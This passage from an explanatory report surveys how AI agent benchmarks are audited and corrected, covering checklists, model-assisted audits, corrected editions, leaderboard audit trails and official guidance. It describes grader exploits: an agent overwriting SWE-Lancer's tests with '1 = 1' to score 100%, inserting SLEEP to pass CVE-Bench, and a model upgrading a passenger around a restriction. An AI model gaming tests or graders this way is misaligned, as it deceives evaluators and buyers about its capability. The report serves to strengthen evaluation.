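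ECP therefore makes the grader's input portable, but whoever writes the checks still decides what passes. Wattamwar and colleagues call it an early proposal and acknowledge that they have no evidence yet that it catches more faults than checking the final answer alone. To test this, they plan to insert known faults into working agents and count how many ECP detects. They also haven't shown that independent versions of the software work together.

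### A checklist of 43 items

The best-known checking procedure is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues compiled from 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* has 20 items on outcome validity, 10 on task validity and 13 on reporting. A benchmark gets one point for each item it satisfies.

For tasks that change a database, one item requires the ground truth to include every state a successful agent could leave the database in. τ²-bench accepted only an unchanged database for the basic economy passenger. A reviewer who regards Opus 4.5's upgrade as legitimate would say that the benchmark fails this item, while one who regards it as a loophole would say that it passes. The item helps reviewers focus on the right question, but they still have to decide for themselves whether the upgrade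 was legitimate.

For code, the checklist recommends measuring test quality with objective figures such as coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. In the Navidrome task, the hidden test ran only 6.7% of the lines the model had added, which would have been a clear warning. High coverage is less informative, because a test that opens an empty file might run every line of the repair without checking that the user can save the file afterwards. Coverage also can't show that a test is too strict.

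The checklist has no items specifically for constraint checkers, such as those that grade trip plans. One of its general items is that builders should verify each task is solvable. TREK has a perfect-scoring reference plan for every solvable task, but its scorer would reject the beach plan for the family in Lisbon.

Other items require no judgement. For example, builders should report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. This alone would have revealed that a do-nothing agent scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks.

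Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, GAIA, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven in task validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Eight didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their design. SWE-Lancer's tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. It could replace them with a statement that is always true, such as 1 = 1, and score 100%.

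The counts of seven don't measure how serious the flaws were. The flaws in WebArena inflated scores by at most 5.2 percentage points, while those in SWE-Lancer could make any score meaningless. The ten benchmarks were also popular ones, not a random sample.

### Did the checklist improve a benchmark?

Zhu and colleagues tested the checklist on CVE-Bench and found two faults in the benchmark's grader. One was in how it detected an attack that extracts data from a website by timing its responses. The attacker tells the database to pause if a guess is correct, so a slow response confirms the guess. The grader looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database's log, but a command can appear there without running. Agents could pass by adding the word SLEEP anywhere in a query, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

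The other fault was in how the grader checked attacks that trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. It checked only whether something had contacted the server, so agents could pass by contacting it directly. Fixing this lowered the success rate by 10 points.

These were large errors, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement. But Zhu and several co-authors had built CVE-Bench themselves, so the trial doesn't show what an outsider would have found with the checklist. They classify the SLEEP fault under the item about including every successful state. That item mainly helps prevent false rejections, but this fault caused false acceptances, so another team could easily read the item and miss the fault. A better trial would give the checklist to some teams and not others, then compare how many faults each group finds.

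### Can models do the checking?

Going through a checklist by hand takes up experts' time, so Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, which uses a language model to compare the four parts of each task and report contradictions. Experts then decide which contradictions are real faults.

On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard helped find 12 faults that the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one task, the instructions name a file of heart recordings called `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads a different file. In another, the agent must list drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading script looks for names such as "Foscarnet". Nine subject experts had helped review the benchmark before its release.

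The researchers found those 12 faults through their own audit, so the count doesn't show how many faults BenchGuard missed. A better test used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a biology benchmark. Independent experts had revised 17 of these tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of the 24 (83.3%), but the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified only 13 (54.2%). The whole audit cost less than $15.

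An issue counts as found in the 83.3% figure if any of the five models reported it, and together the models produced 383 reports. Tu and colleagues classed 272 of these as unmatched to the experts' revisions. They sorted through the unmatched reports in under an hour and found five more problems that looked real. Most of the rest were minor points or matters of scientific judgement, so acting on every report would mean making many unnecessary changes.

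In one case BenchGuard found, the reference solution removed two samples, KL3 and WL3, before analysing the data, a step missing from the instructions. All five models detected the omission, but the expert reviewers had not flagged it. Tu and colleagues suspect that experts overlook such faults because they know why a step makes sense and forget that an agent can't know about it.

BenchGuard's accuracy on the three running examples is unknown. Tu and colleagues leave web tasks, interactive tool use and repairs to whole code bases for future work.

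### Corrected editions

Once an audit finds faults in a benchmark, its builders can release a corrected edition. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) presents such an edition of a benchmark in which agents move data from several sources into one database and then calculate new tables from it. Before the correction, SWE-Agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had produced only 46 of the 203 required tables correctly. A table counts as correct only if every column matches the stored answer.

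The researchers examined 81 tasks that the agent had failed and reported that 82.7% contained at least one fault in the benchmark. In 55 tasks, both the benchmark and the agent were at fault, and only 12 tasks failed purely because of the benchmark. When mismatches were counted by column, the benchmark was responsible for 33% of them.

Many of these mismatches were trivial. In one, the agent gave Aruba's economic growth rate as 0.0441, while the stored answer was 4.41. Other stored answers could not be fixed. One column was supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user" of a website. The stored answer marked posts by users with a reputation score of exactly 995, though others had scores above 87,000. Three engineers independently worked out the correct answers for 30 such columns. Pairs of them agreed only 57.8% of the time on average, so Zanoli and colleagues deleted the columns.

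Two benchmark teams handled ambiguous instructions differently. Zanoli and colleagues kept 32 ambiguous columns because they think agents should learn to cope with ambiguity. One of these columns is for the number of matches a football team won in "the 2010 season", which could mean the season that began in 2010 or the one that ended then. When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro for its second version, they instead wrote missing requirements into the instructions. Both policies are defensible, but they reward different skills, and there is no common rule for choosing between them.

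Corrections also make old and new scores incomparable:

| Agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original edition | Corrected edition |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | 46 of 203 (22.7%) | 66 of 203 (32.5%) |
| A simpler agent (ReAct) | 41 of 203 (20.2%) | 66 of 203 (32.5%) |

SWE-Agent's published result is 46 tables right, but it gets 66 on the corrected edition. A new agent that got 61 on the corrected edition would therefore be worse than SWE-Agent, even though its score is higher than the published one. Adding a fixed number to old scores wouldn't make them comparable, since SWE-Agent gained 20 tables and the other agent gained 25.

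The builders can regrade saved work if they changed only the grader, but the agents have to attempt the tasks again if the instructions changed too. One full run of SWE-Agent on ELT-Bench took more than two days and cost $343 in fees.

The audit examined only columns that the original script had rejected, so it could correct wrong rejections but could not find columns that the script had wrongly accepted. Some of the 66 tables may therefore still be wrong.

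### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Readers of a leaderboard rarely see any of this. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model, unaware that OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark. He proposes one norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Alongside each score, the publisher would report:

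- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which unstated details the tests require
- what the builders did to keep answers from leaking into training data
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

A buyer could learn a lot from the second score. On SWE-bench Verified, the top submissions did far worse on the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged as overspecified than on the others, and a buyer can't see that difference in a single overall score.

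If the published trail names the unstated details, such as `get_annotation`, developers may end up training new models on them, and the tests will then measure what the models have memorized. The checklist recommends keeping some tasks private for this reason. Publishers could instead report how many tests have hidden requirements and show the details only to an independent auditor, although readers would have to trust the auditor.

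Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for the previous model. It didn't disclose what the tasks were or how it had checked them, so outsiders can't tell whether the gain came from better code or from flaws in the grader.

### What official bodies have published

In January 2026, NIST's CAISI released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices that also covers agents. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that, according to the draft, automated benchmarks suit structured, verifiable and stable tasks better than subjective or changing ones. The draft is therefore more useful for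 checking the booking than for judging which of two good trips to Lisbon is better.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) calls for more attention to reliability, including repeated runs of each task. It also warns that grading errors distort some measures more than others. When the Princeton researchers tested whether agents could predict their own failures on τ-bench, a wrong answer key made agents look overconfident when their confidence was justified.

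The most international guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), does not cover agents. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union. For agents, it refers readers to other documents, including the checklist by Zhu and colleagues. It does recommend using the same criteria and graders for every model, giving each edition of a test a version number, and comparing model judges' verdicts with human verdicts on a representative sample.

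The Network doesn't say how closely a judge must agree with people. Wattamwar and colleagues set a minimum kappa of 0.6 on 100 or more labelled examples. A fixed threshold can be unfair because kappa depends on how common each verdict is, so two judges that agree with people equally often can fall on opposite sides of it.

Other official documents deal with neighbouring questions:

- NIST's AI 800-3 describes statistical methods for estimating a model's accuracy and the uncertainty around it.
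- A NIST testing programme announced in July 2026 will offer common data, metrics and scoring, using datasets that developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Language tasks are a planned extension.
- NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative is one of several efforts on agents that NIST (2026) lists alongside research on how to measure them.
- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility, as the International Network notes.
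- A technical specification from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, quoted in the Princeton University comment, defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure". It leaves open who decides what is required.

None of these documents prescribes a method for grading agents. An airline that followed all of them would still have to decide whether its agent may upgrade a passenger to get around a restriction.

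### Common rules or private ones?

Zhu et al. and Ganhotra make the strongest case for common rules. Buyers compare models by their scores, which they can't do sensibly if every company chooses its own tasks, grades them in secret and publishes only the result. Hamin and Edelman also want shared expectations, but separately for each benchmark. For example, everyone who runs a given benchmark should know whether agents may search the internet.

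The case for private grading starts from the fact that organisations define success differently. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from NIST, supports private grading with a method for assessments that each organisation adapts to its own goals. Epoch AI grades models by the standard it expects of its own staff, and OpenAI has called for more privately written tasks because models memorise public ones. According to Wattamwar and colleagues, Anthropic advises developers to start with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. The International Network warns that automatic grading in general can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can score easily instead of what they wanted to measure.

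The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different things. If one airline permits the upgrade for basic economy passengers and another forbids it, both can still use Inspect, report the score of a do-nothing agent and publish their graders' error rates. The two airlines' scores would still not be comparable, but managers at each could judge how far to trust their own.

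However, checking a private grader takes work. In the tool-calling audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, expert review took about 11 minutes per task. At that rate, reviewing 100 attempts would take about 18 hours. The airline would have to repeat much of that work whenever it changed its policy. A small airline might reasonably settle for a public benchmark whose rules don't quite match its own.
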